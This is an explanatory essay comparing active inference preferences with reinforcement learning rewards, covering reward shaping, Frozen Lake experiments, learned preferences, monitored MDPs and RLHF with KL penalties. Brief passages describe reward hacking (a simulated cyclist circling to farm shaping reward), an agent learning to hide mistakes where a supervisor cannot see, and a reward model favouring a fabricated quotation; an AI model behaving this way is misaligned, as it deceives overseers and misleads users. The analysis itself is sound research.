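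Many of the agents succeeded only because of how they chose their moves. Like the standard agents that Da Costa and colleagues analysed, they added up the probabilities of the plans starting with each move and took the move with the highest total, not the first move of the most probable plan. All six successful plans begin by going right or down, and their combined probability was usually enough to select a good move even when the most probable plan was a bad one.

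Torresan and colleagues also recommend soft goals to limit the problem. In the example, however, softening the goal alone makes it worse. If the preferred distribution were flat, the familiar route would have a risk of 8.8 and the unfamiliar plan would have none. The familiar route would rank ahead only if the goal were so hard that each of the other tiles had a preferred probability below about one in seven million.

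A preference that rises steeply towards the goal also works. In this grid, the agent takes the familiar route if each tile is more than 81 times as preferred as a tile one move further away. Shaping with hard goals works better. If the preferred distribution assigns a probability of 0.92 to the correct tile at each step, the intended route's total risk is 0.33, while the unfamiliar plan's is still 7.6.

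### Shaping that can't change the best policy

Shaping can go wrong when the agent pursues the intermediate rewards instead of the goal. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a target and rewarded it for making progress. Riding away from the target carried no penalty, so the cyclist learned to ride in circles.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), which is a number for each state, and adds the following bonus to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

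F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a policy is optimal with the bonus if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds in every environment, so even a poorly chosen potential doesn't change which policies are optimal. They also proved that for any bonus that doesn't have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which every policy that is optimal with the bonus is suboptimal without it.

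The proof of the guarantee is short. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If runs can end, the potential has to be zero where they end. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change.

For example, suppose there is no discounting and the potential is minus the number of moves to the goal. A robot then earns 1 for each move towards the goal and loses 1 for each move away, so it gains nothing by going back and forth. If it lost nothing for moving away, it could go back and forth forever, collecting rewards without reaching the goal.

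### Do shaped preferences have the same guarantee?

A designer could try to shape a preferred distribution in the same way, by multiplying the preferred probability of each next state s′ by exp(Φ(s′) − Φ(s)). But the probabilities must add up to 1, so the designer then has to divide each by their total. This cancels the factor exp(−Φ(s)), which is the same for every next state. The resulting distribution favours states with a high potential but does not penalise the agent for leaving them.

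This can keep an agent away from its goal. Suppose the goal is on the next tile but behind a wall, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The way round takes five moves, through tiles at distances 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the agent stays where it is for five steps, the distances add up to 5, but if it takes the detour, they add up to 8. The shaping therefore favours staying by 3 nats, and the original preference for the goal must outweigh this.

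The guarantee does carry over if the designer adds the potential terms to the log preferences and doesn't normalise afterwards. Active inference usually has no discounting, so the added terms cancel over a plan just as they do for reward. If the last state always has a potential of zero, every plan's score changes by the same amount, so the plans keep their order and their softmax probabilities. However, the shaped preference is then a preferred distribution plus an ordinary shaping reward, and is no longer a probability distribution over next states.

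Shaping that preserves the ranking of complete plans can't help an agent that already scores those plans correctly. It helps agents that learn values by trial and error. It can also help agents that look only a few steps ahead, if the designer keeps the potential of the last state in the score as an estimate of the rewards beyond that point. But shaping is then no longer guaranteed to preserve the ranking, and a bad potential can make the agent choose a worse plan.

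The shaped preferences in Torresan and colleagues' experiment don't have the guarantee either. All six routes reach the goal in four moves, but the preferences favour one of them. When they assign a probability of 0.92 to the intended tile at each step, the intended route has a total risk of 0.33, while a route that shares only its last tile has a risk of 13.9. That is higher than the risk of a plan whose results are completely unknown, even though the route reaches the goal just as quickly as the intended one.

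The intermediate goals can also compete with the final one. Suppose the intended route goes right twice and then down twice, and something blocks the tile below the top right corner. One agent follows the route for two moves and then stands still. Another reaches the goal by going right, down, down and right. Each is on its preferred tile at two of the four steps, so both have a total risk of about 9.4. The designer can favour the second agent by making the final preference stronger than the others, but has to think of this in advance.

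### How much shaping matters when the agent has a good model

Sajid and colleagues compared shaped rewards and shaped preferences in a three-by-three version of Frozen Lake, a standard test problem. An agent has to cross the ice to a frisbee without falling into a hole. An episode ends when the agent reaches the frisbee, falls into a hole, or has made 15 moves. Reaching the frisbee scores 100, and the shortest route takes three moves.

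The experiment compared three agents. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, learns the value of each action by trial and error, without a model. The Bayesian reinforcement learning agent samples 50 possible worlds from its beliefs, calculates the value of each action in each world and averages the results. The active inference agent has a preferred distribution with the same relative weights as the rewards. For example, a reward of −100 becomes a log preference of −ln 5, or about −1.6.

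The table gives each agent's average score over 100 episodes, with the average number of moves in brackets.

| Reward for frisbee | Reward for hole | Reward for other tiles | Q-learning | Bayesian RL | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (15.00) | 39.94 (9.17) | 44.00 (8.67) |
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 (15.00) | 0 (15.00) | 0 (15.00) |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 95.32 (3.58) | 99.74 (3.00) | 99.50 (3.07) |
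| 100 | −100 | 0 | 95.56 (3.53) | 99.77 (3.02) | 99.52 (3.03) |
| 100 | 0 | −10 | 96.00 (3.48) | 99.89 (3.00) | 99.47 (3.00) |
| 100 | −100 | −10 | 96.47 (3.42) | 99.79 (3.01) | 99.58 (3.00) |

Once there is a reward for the frisbee, further shaping makes almost no difference to the two agents with models. Q-learning takes slightly fewer moves when all the other tiles have a negative reward. Sajid and colleagues explain that both agents' models specify from the start which two tiles hold the frisbee and the hole, but not which tile holds which. These agents have very few places to look, so even a sparse reward is easy for them to find.

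With a penalty for the hole and no reward for the frisbee, all three agents wander until time runs out. The model-based agents avoid both special tiles, because either might be the hole. The active inference agent also values information, but visiting one of the two tiles would reveal only one bit, or 0.69 nats, while the expected penalty from an even chance of the hole is at least 0.8.

Sajid and colleagues conclude that active inference and Bayesian reinforcement learning are implicitly equivalent here, as long as the preferences come from a reward function. The results support this, but they also show that the task is easy. An experiment to distinguish the two approaches would need a goal that is harder for both agents to find.

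### Planning backwards from the goal

An agent with a good model can pursue a sparse preference if it plans far enough ahead. *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a grid whose goal is eight moves away. If the agent prefers only the goal and looks fewer than eight moves ahead, all its options seem equally good. If its preference rises gradually towards the goal, looking four moves ahead is enough.

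An agent that scores every action sequence can't look much further ahead, since eight possible actions at each of 15 steps already give about 35 trillion sequences. Sophisticated inference, which plans a separate response to each outcome, needs even more computation if it searches the whole tree of possible futures. It can skip unlikely branches, but may then miss a goal deep in the tree.

Paul and colleagues avoid the search by applying backward induction, the method from Da Costa and colleagues' proofs, to expected free energy. Their agent works back from the last step to the present and keeps the scores for each step in a table. For 100 states, four actions and 30 steps, the formulas in the paper imply about 12,000 calculations, compared with about 10²⁰ for scoring every action sequence and 10⁷⁸ for the full tree. (The paper's own table gives somewhat lower figures.)

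Paul and colleagues tested the method in mazes, over 100 runs with different random seeds. The agents started from random squares and had to learn how the maze worked. In the harder versions, noise affected a quarter of moves and a quarter of observations. The backward planner preferred only the goal square and looked 80 steps ahead. It performed about as well as Dyna-Q, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns a model and practises on it. In the first few episodes, the planner took longer to reach the goal than an agent that moved at random, which Paul and colleagues attribute to exploration.

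The backward planner did better than Dyna-Q when the goal moved to a new random square every ten episodes. Paul and colleagues explain that an active inference agent can replace its preferred distribution, while Dyna-Q has to revise the values it has learned. A reinforcement learning agent could do the same if it kept its reward function separate from its model and replanned after each change. The advantage comes from keeping the goal separate and replanning, not from writing the goal as a distribution.

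### Preferences that rise towards the goal

Paul and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, in which the agent looks only one step ahead but learns a better preference. It gives every observation a desirability c and updates this after each step:

c(oₜ) ← (1 − η)c(oₜ) + η exp(rₜ)c(oₜ₊₁)

Here rₜ is the reward and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. A softmax then turns the desirabilities into a preferred distribution. The rule is adapted from Z-learning, a method in control theory.

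Suppose the goal has a desirability of 1 and every move has a reward of −0.1. If each observation reliably leads to the next one on the route, the rule converges to desirabilities of exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.90 one move from the goal, 0.82 two moves away and 0.74 three moves away. The logarithm of the desirability is the total reward still to come, so the agent has learned a value function and is using it as a preference. An agent that looks one step ahead can follow these numbers straight to the goal. The missing −Φ(s) term doesn't affect its choices, because it compares only states it could reach from the same starting point.

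This agent improved with practice but did less well than the backward planner. Its results don't show that preferences can replace rewards, because its update rule takes the reward as an input. The designer still writes a sparse reward, and the agent turns it into a preference that is easier to follow.

Robotics researchers do something similar when the only feedback is whether a robot succeeded. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) treats success and failure in real robot data as a preference for the successful attempt over the failed one, and trains a reward model on these comparisons. Such a model can guide a robot during an attempt, while the original signal only shows whether the whole attempt succeeded.

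An agent that already has a map needs no reward to work out a preference that rises as it nears its goal. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026) adds an "inductive cost" to the expected free energy of each plan. The agent selects a state it intends to reach, and every other state has a cost proportional to its distance from that state on the agent's map. Each move toward the intended state then improves the score, even if the agent will see nothing it prefers until it arrives.

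Their agent has two levels. The lower level controls movement around a maze of 105 locations, while the upper level learns the order in which four places provide rewards and selects the next place to visit. The upper level generates the intermediate goals that Torresan and colleagues had to write by hand. When the rewards move but their number and order stay the same, the agent keeps what it knows about the sequence and learns only the new locations. According to the paper, the agent outperforms agents that have to learn each arrangement separately.

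The quality of the inductive cost depends on the quality of the agent's map. Van de Maele and colleagues trained the lower level on the maze beforehand, to mimic rodents that already know their surroundings, so the agent never had to navigate an unfamiliar place. All the agents they compared used the same lower level, including the inductive cost, so the experiments measure the benefit of learning the sequence but not the contribution of the inductive cost.

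## No reward at all: flat preferences and preferences the agent forms itself

A sparse reward still defines a goal, even if the agent rarely receives it. When researchers say that an agent has "no reward", they can mean any of three things:

- The agent has flat preferences, so no outcome is better than any other.
- The agent has no preferences yet but will form them from experience.
- The task has a reward, but the agent can't observe it, perhaps because the person who gives it has left the room.

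An agent with flat preferences gives each of N possible observations a preferred probability of 1/N. Its expected log preference is then −ln N whatever it does, and its expected free energy is ln N minus the expected information gain, so it chooses the policy that it expects to be most informative. A reward maximiser that receives the same reward for everything has no basis for choosing, because every policy earns the same total over a fixed number of steps.

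### Flat preferences on the frozen lake

Sajid and colleagues compared these situations in their Frozen Lake task, where one of two tiles holds a frisbee worth 100 points and the other is a hole. Except in the shaping experiment, they ran five agents for 500 episodes each and repeated this 200 times. The frisbee stayed in place in one version and swapped places with the hole five times in the other.

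Two of the agents used Q-learning. One took a random action 10% of the time, while the other began with only random actions and gradually stopped taking them. The third was a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The fourth was an active inference agent with a log preference of 4 for the frisbee and −4 for the hole, which makes the frisbee about 3,000 times as preferred as the hole. The fifth was the same agent with flat preferences.

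| Agent | Average score, frisbee stays put | Average score, frisbee moves |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, random actions phased out | 80.44 | 65.13 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Active inference, flat preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

The agent with flat preferences scored about 50 because finding the hole is as informative as finding the frisbee. Either discovery reveals where both are. Sajid and colleagues add that once the agent knows the layout, it has nothing left to learn and its behaviour no longer has a purpose.

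The scores are poor evidence of this fading. An agent that moved at random would reach one of the two tiles within 15 moves in about 79% of episodes, so it would score about 39. The average of 50 suggests that the agent with flat preferences kept reaching one of the tiles in nearly every episode, long after it should have known the layout.

With no rewards in the shaping experiment, the Bayesian agent scored about 40 in 9.2 moves. By the same calculation, a random walk would do about as well (39.4 in 9.2 moves), which casts doubt on Sajid and colleagues' interpretation of the score as a sign of exploration. The active inference agent did only slightly better.

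A further test gives better evidence of curiosity. The agent had flat preferences and had to learn what it would observe on each tile. In its first episode it moved only to new tiles, and in later episodes it tried new routes.

Curiosity of this kind should fade as the agent learns. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) explains that the agent learns by counting how often each state and observation occur together, and that large counts leave little uncertainty to resolve. For example, an agent that has counted one green and one grey reading on a tile expects to gain 0.19 nats of information from the next reading. With 50 of each, it expects to gain only 0.005 nats.

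### Why one agent coped when the frisbee moved

The active inference agent's largest advantage came when the frisbee moved. After the first swap, the Q-learning and Bayesian agents did badly for about 40 episodes, while the active inference agent recovered after one. Its score of 98.90 is what an agent would get if it guessed in the first episode and then failed once after each of the five swaps.

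It could do this because its model already contained both possible layouts. The model had 18 hidden states, one for each combination of nine locations and two layouts. The agent could therefore infer where the frisbee was after falling into the hole once.

The Bayesian agent instead had to learn where rewards occurred by adding up evidence. Suppose such an agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for each tile, then finds the frisbee on the same tile 20 times. It estimates the chance of a reward there as 21/22. After a swap, it needs more than 20 failures before that estimate falls below the one half it assigns to an untried tile. In the experiment, the Bayesian agent took longer to adapt after each successive swap because its old evidence kept accumulating.

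Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with explicit beliefs about the layout might do as well. A reward maximiser with the same 18-state model could also change direction after one fall. The experiment therefore shows the value of knowing in advance how a goal might move, but gives little evidence that the goal should be specified as a preferred distribution.

### Learning a preference by counting

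An active inference agent can also learn its preferred distribution. It usually does this with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over probability distributions. The Dirichlet distribution has one positive number, called a count, for each outcome, and the average preferred probability of an outcome is its count divided by the total of all the counts. Each time the agent observes an outcome, it adds a learning rate α to that outcome's count.

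Suppose the possible outcomes of an episode are the frisbee, the hole and running out of time, and each starts with a count of 1. The agent then falls into the hole in five episodes. With α = 1, the update is:

| Outcome | Count before | Preferred probability before | Count after | Preferred probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisbee | 1 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Hole | 1 | 0.333 | 6 | 0.750 |
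| Out of time | 1 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.125 |

The hole is now six times as preferred as the frisbee, an advantage of ln 6 (1.79 nats). This is only because the agent has observed the hole more often.

Under this rule, a chance outcome can become the agent's goal. Suppose the agent always reaches either the frisbee or the hole, and ignores information. If it picks whichever it prefers, the first episode is a coin toss and every later episode repeats the result. If it instead chooses in proportion to its preferred probabilities, its behaviour follows a standard urn model from probability theory. With initial counts of 1, the share of episodes that end in the hole is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

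Old counts also make a preference hard to change. After 100 falls, the agent would need to find the frisbee 100 times to like both equally. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) warns that beliefs learned by counting become entrenched unless the agent gradually forgets old evidence.

### The agents that learned to like holes

Sajid and colleagues gave a simulated agent flat initial preferences and let it learn new ones, while keeping its model of the lake fixed. The agent learned to prefer the hole if it happened to keep falling in, or the frisbee if it happened to keep finding it. It learned separate preferences for each time step, so it could prefer to be on the ice at first and in the hole from the fourth step.

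The agent then learned both its preferences and what it would observe on each tile. It explored at first because it could learn something from every tile. After five episodes, it went straight to the hole.

Sajid and colleagues consider this agent successful because active inference, as they define it, requires an agent to learn and maintain a consistent pattern of behaviour but does not require it to collect rewards. They describe the agent as having learned what kind of creature it is. They accept that the result would be clearly undesirable to anyone who wants the agent to find the frisbee.

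A designer could object that a goal formed from habit may not be the goal they intended. The preference depends on early luck, and the agent can't use it to recognize that its early luck was bad. The definition of success doesn't rule out bad habits, because any stable habit satisfies it, including repeatedly falling into a hole.

The biological version of the argument is stronger, because an animal that learned to prefer deadly places would not survive. On the frozen lake, the experimenters start a new episode after each fall, so falling never threatens the agent's existence. Mazzaglia and colleagues note that living things may tie their preferences to signals such as hunger and body temperature, but that choosing the right preferences for an artificial agent can be difficult.

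### Grey walls and changing maps

In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021), Sajid, Tigas and colleagues tried the counting method with neural networks. Their system, Pepper, first learns a model of its environment. It then stops training the model and updates only its preferences after each episode. The preferences can be over the model's hidden states or a signal that shows what kind of tile the agent is on.

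In a 16-by-16 version of Frozen Lake, agents that learned preferences over hidden states behaved differently depending on how often the map changed:

- On a map that never changed, they soon settled in a small area and stayed there.
- When the map changed every 20 steps, they explored most widely, because no state became familiar enough to dominate.
- When the map changed at every step, they headed for one of two favourite locations and ignored the changes.

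Exploration therefore depended partly on whether the agent could form a habit in its world. In a separate test, agents that discarded their old preferences every five episodes kept exploring more consistently.

The second environment was a small three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles and grey walls. Agents that learned preferences came to prefer looking at the walls, and those that started beside a wall tended to stay there. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues attribute this partly to how quickly the agents accumulated counts for grey walls.

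This revives the dark room objection. The usual reply relies on built-in preferences, but an agent that learns all its preferences from what it sees has no built-in ones. If it often sees a dull view, that view can become its goal.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues acknowledge that without a reward function "we forego control over the agent's behaviour", and they advise against using Pepper for tasks such as driving. In 2025, Torresan and colleagues still listed preferences learned by counting as a topic for future work.

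Pepper also relies on reinforcement learning more than the term "reward-free" suggests. According to the paper's appendix, the agent collected data for its model by pursuing an intrinsic reward, one it calculates for itself. This reward was high where the outputs of several neural networks differed, which led the agent to unfamiliar parts of the map.

### Does reinforcement learning have anything to say without a reward?

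Sajid and colleagues argue that a method that maximises reward can't produce meaningful behaviour when there are no rewards. They know that reinforcement learning researchers use curiosity bonuses, but regard these as additions that make sense only if they eventually help the agent earn reward.

This is correct if "reward" means only a signal from the environment. But Wei showed that expected free energy is equivalent to a reward on the agent's beliefs. Reinforcement learning methods can also train an agent without external reward.

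In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 standard environments, including Atari games. The agents received no score from the game, only an intrinsic reward when their predictions were wrong. They still performed surprisingly well by the games' own scoring, probably because many games show something new when a player makes progress. The method had trouble with randomness, because an agent can keep getting rewards for prediction errors that learning can't remove.

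In a predictable world, curiosity based on prediction error fades for much the same reason that the flat-preference agent should lose its purpose. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* points out that once predictions are perfect, the curiosity bonus is zero everywhere and no longer affects what the agent does. The paper instead trains an agent to match a target distribution of states. A designer with no preference between states can choose a uniform target, which makes the agent spread its visits as evenly as possible. Even after the agent knows every state, it still has a reason to return to those it has visited less often.

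In expected free energy, a flat preferred distribution therefore makes the agent indifferent to where it goes, apart from what it can learn there. When the same distribution is used as a target for how often the agent visits each place, it requires the agent to go everywhere.

Reinforcement learning also has a close counterpart to preferences learned from experience. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded an agent for reaching states that resembled those it had already seen in the same episode:

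r(s) = ln p(s)

Here p is a distribution the agent fits to its own history and updates after every step. The agent uses this learned log preference as an ordinary reward.

The method worked well where the world keeps disrupting the agent. In Tetris, the agent learned nearly perfect play without being told the rules or the score. A game begins with an empty board, so boards with few blocks are familiar and a tall pile is surprising. Other agents learned to dodge fireballs and keep a simulated body from falling. But Berseth and colleagues expected the method to do poorly on most Atari games, where an agent can often keep things familiar by doing very little.

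It therefore succeeds only if the familiar states are also the ones the designer wants. The designer can influence which states are familiar by adding chosen examples to the agent's history at the start. Berseth and colleagues did this with pictures of Tetris boards, and the agent tried to reproduce the patterns. The same approach would also work for the frozen lake. If the frisbee starts with a count of 100 and the hole with a count of 1, a few accidental falls won't matter. But by choosing those counts, the designer has specified the goal instead of leaving the agent to form it.

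### Exploring before anyone chooses the goal

Sometimes a designer intends to provide a reward later. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm that will have to perform dozens of tasks, where exploring again for each one would be expensive.

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) divide the problem into two phases. In the first, the agent explores without knowing the reward. In the second, it receives a reward function and must find a good policy using only the data it has already collected.

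Their algorithm creates its own temporary rewards. For each state and each step of an episode, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and uses an existing method to learn a policy for getting there. It then collects data by choosing among the resulting policies at random. States that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability have little effect on the expected reward of any policy.

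With high probability, the data are good enough to find a near-optimal policy for any number of reward functions, even if someone chooses them after seeing the data. To guarantee a policy within ε of the best, the algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows in proportion to

H⁵S²A/ε²

where H is the length of an episode, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. This leaves out logarithms and terms that matter less when ε is small.

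Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the S² growth in episodes, where S is the number of states. If the agent knows the reward in advance, the number of episodes grows only with S. Exploring without a reward therefore takes about S times as many episodes, or roughly 100 times as many for 100 states. By this measure, it becomes worthwhile when there are more tasks than states.

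This agent explores to prepare for goals it doesn't know yet, a purpose that the flat-preference agent's curiosity lacks. The designer can also calculate how much exploration is enough. Reinforcement learning can therefore explain quite a lot about behaviour without rewards.

### When the supervisor leaves the room

An agent that can't see its reward needs to behave differently from one that has no goal. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who scores an agent's work and then leaves. The agent no longer receives scores, but its task hasn't changed.

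A monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, represents this with an environment that produces a reward at every step and a monitor that shows the agent either the true reward or nothing. The agent can affect the monitor, for instance by turning on a sensor.

A missing reward is different from a reward of zero. Suppose a supervisor deducts 0.1 points for each mistake and gives no points for good work. An agent that treats missing scores as zeros would learn to make its mistakes where the supervisor can't see them. With a sparse reward, the agent observes the zeros and can learn from them.

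The agent may have to give up some reward to see what its reward is. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect a large coin or a small one, but it sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button to turn on a monitor. Every step with the monitor on reduces its reward. An agent that is optimistic about unknown rewards assumes that both coins are equally valuable, so it takes the small one because it is closer. It can discover its mistake only by pressing the button, which seems to waste reward.

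If some rewards can never be observed, no amount of exploration can guarantee the best policy. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls the case "hopeless" when the agent can never observe any rewards.

Kazemipour and colleagues recommend caution when only some rewards are unobservable. Their agent tries to observe every reward it can, then assumes that any reward it has never seen is the lowest possible. In their example, going up leads to gold, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest. The agent can never see which is on the left, so it chooses the gold. It may miss the treasure, but it gets the best result it can guarantee. In tests on more than four dozen benchmarks, the algorithm learned faster than the previous algorithm.

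If the supervisor left, an agent with flat preferences would abandon the task, and an agent that learned its preferences by counting might replace the task with whatever it happened to do next. An active inference agent with a fixed preference over the results of its work could carry on, and so could a reinforcement learning agent that calculates its own reward from those results.

### Language models that choose their own activities

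Recent experiments with language models give agents much more freedom. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put a coding assistant in control of a body on a simulated island. They gave it no task and automatically told it to continue whenever it stopped. In the main experiment, 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours on the island. The island and the agent's working context reset every hour, but the agent kept its written notes.

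The agents climbed hills, built towers, tested the physics of thrown blocks and invented sports. They also made up rules, such as hopping around a circle of eight blocks without touching the ground. They started under identical conditions, but their histories diverged. One agent never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its time laying out patterns.

Afterwards, the researchers tested the agents on four measurable goals, including building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. They generally did better than agents with no experience of the island. Deleting an agent's notes about a technique made the agent worse at the task that required it, and deleting a false belief improved performance. As in reward-free exploration, what the agents had learned was useful for goals they received later.

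But the agents started with some preferences. In the main experiment, a file described each agent as curious, easily bored and interested in learning. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without this file and with a shorter prompt, but training had already shaped what even these agents' language model tends to do. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) similarly argues that when an agent proposes its own tasks, its system prompt and design still limit which tasks it chooses, even if the instruction is as vague as to maximise its long-term creative impact.

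*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that improves through practice in virtual worlds. Google's Gemini model invents tasks for the agent and scores its attempts, and the agent trains on the scored experience. A person doesn't have to write a reward for each task, but the agent still learns from a reward that another model supplies.

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an agent's norms must arise from its own organisation. The paper counts active inference and intrinsic motivation as steps towards this standard, but concludes that no method meets it yet. The hole-seeking agents don't meet it either, because falling into a hole doesn't affect anything that keeps them running.

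## Preferences learned from people and what happens when they are wrong

A designer who can't write down a goal may still be able to convey it by demonstrating the task, supplying a picture of the finished result, or saying which of two results they prefer. Active inference would have a practical advantage if preferred distributions were easier to learn from such evidence than rewards.

When a goal can be shown in pictures, a distribution over preferred observations seems easier to specify than a reward. Mazzaglia and colleagues note that such a preference requires only snapshots of the world in the right state. A photograph of a tidy room is much easier to provide than a formula for tidiness. But the photograph also shows the time on the clock and the weather outside, and one can't tell from a single picture which of these details matter. Someone would have to supply many pictures in which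 the clock and the weather vary while the floor stays clear. Mazzaglia and colleagues add that active inference systems have rarely used such preferences because images are hard to match, and that how to define an artificial agent's preferences is still unresolved for many practical applications.

### Learning a preferred distribution from demonstrations

A demonstration shows how to reach a goal as well as what the goal is. This matters in tasks like the mountain car, where the car has to back away from the goal before it can reach it. A designer would typically specify the preference as a bell curve centred on the goal and use it at every step, which favours driving straight at the hill. Shin and colleagues call this a global preference and replace it with a local one learned from an expert.

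The method has two stages. First, a neural network learns to predict the expert's next observation from the current one, and its prediction becomes the preferred distribution P\*(o′|o). The agent then learns the task by Q-learning, where the reward at each step is ln P\*(o′|o) plus an information term. Suppose that, at one point in the valley, the expert's next position is further left 95% of the time. Moving left then adds ln 0.95 = −0.05 to the reward and moving right adds ln 0.05 = −3.0, so the agent learns to back up.

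Shin and colleagues trained the preferences on 5,000 pairs of successive observations and averaged their results over 50 runs. In Mountain Car, agents with the global preference learned very little, while those with the learned preference did much better. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the global preference only slowed learning. Shin and colleagues did not test a global preference in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, because it was unclear what that preference should be. The information term made no significant difference in any of the tasks.

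The experts in these experiments were programs from a public collection of trained reinforcement learning agents. So somebody had already written a reward for each task, and the agent learned its preferences from programs trained to maximise that reward. The experiments show that an agent can learn a useful preference from a competent demonstrator, but not how well this works with human demonstrators, who make mistakes and have habits irrelevant to the task.

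### What the expert sees and what the expert wants

The established alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. The problem is ill-posed because many reward functions explain the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. The maximum entropy method deals with this by assuming that the expert follows a path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward, and finding the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable.

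Shin and colleagues say that their approach avoids the ill-posed problem. It does so by learning what the expert usually observes next, which is easier to learn than what the expert wants but can differ from it. Suppose an expert angler catches a fish on 5% of casts. The learned preference gives a catch a probability of 0.05 and an empty line 0.95, so the log preference is −3.0 for a catch and −0.05 for an empty line. An agent that found a spot where half of all casts succeed would score much worse than the expert, whether the objective was to maximise the log preference or to match the distribution. Inverse reinforcement learning could avoid this mistake by inferring why the angler chose that spot over others with fewer fish.

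In Mountain Car and CartPole, the learned preference outperformed maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and needed far fewer episodes. However, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning had to divide the possible states into a grid, and it failed to learn Acrobot, probably because the grid became too large. Behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's actions without any practice in the environment, did about as well as the learned preference in Mountain Car and Acrobot, and better in CartPole. But learning a preference requires only observations, such as a video, while cloning also requires a record of the expert's actions.

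### Comparisons between two answers

Developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that explains these choices, and the language model then trains to earn high scores. The usual assumption is that the probability of someone choosing answer x over answer y is

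P(x preferred to y) = 1/(1 + exp(R(y) − R(x)))

If 75% of people choose x, the difference in reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. The comparison reveals only this difference.

The same data could also define a preferred distribution, so people do the same work to supply either one. With P\* proportional to exp(R), answer x would be three times as probable as y. But a reward maximiser always gives answer x, while an agent that matches the distribution gives y a quarter of the time. Giving y that often makes sense if a quarter of readers have different tastes, but not if a quarter of the judgments were careless.

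Annotators often disagree with one another. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two influential RLHF projects in which annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. It also notes that most projects recruited their annotators from one or two parts of the world, so their preferences may not represent the public's.

### How a KL penalty turns a reward into a distribution

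A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. If it is trained only to maximise expected reward, the best solution is to put all the probability on the text with the highest score, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. This would happen even with a perfect reward model, because the objective doesn't include variety.

The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from a reference model π₀, which is normally a copy of the model from before this stage of training. The objective becomes

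J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where x is an answer, r(x) is its reward, and β sets the price of each nat of divergence. To find the best π, define a new distribution

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all answers. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = β[ln π\*(x) − ln π₀(x) + ln Z]

Substituting this for r(x) in the objective makes the two π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

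J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

Since β ln Z does not depend on π, maximising J is the same as minimising the divergence from π\*, which is zero only when π = π\*. The training target is therefore the distribution π\*, although the developer wrote the objective as a reward with a penalty. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of this proof, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gets the same result with calculus.

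Suppose a model can give three answers to a history question. One is vague, one is accurate, and one is polished but relies on an invented quotation. The reward model doesn't detect the fabrication and gives the polished answer the highest score.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 60% | 28% | 0.2% |
| Accurate | 1 | 30% | 38% | 5.2% |
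| Polished but false | 2 | 10% | 34% | 94.6% |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.94 |

At β = 1, multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(2) = 7.39 gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each by their sum gives the percentages in the table. At β = 0.25, the last two factors grow to 55 and 2,981, and the false answer gets most of the probability.

This target has the same form as the preferred distributions in earlier sections, with 1/β in place of the precision λ. However, it applies the reward to the reference model's probabilities, whereas P\* ∝ exp(λR) applies it to a uniform distribution over outcomes. It is also a distribution over the model's answers, which are its actions, rather than over its observations of the world.

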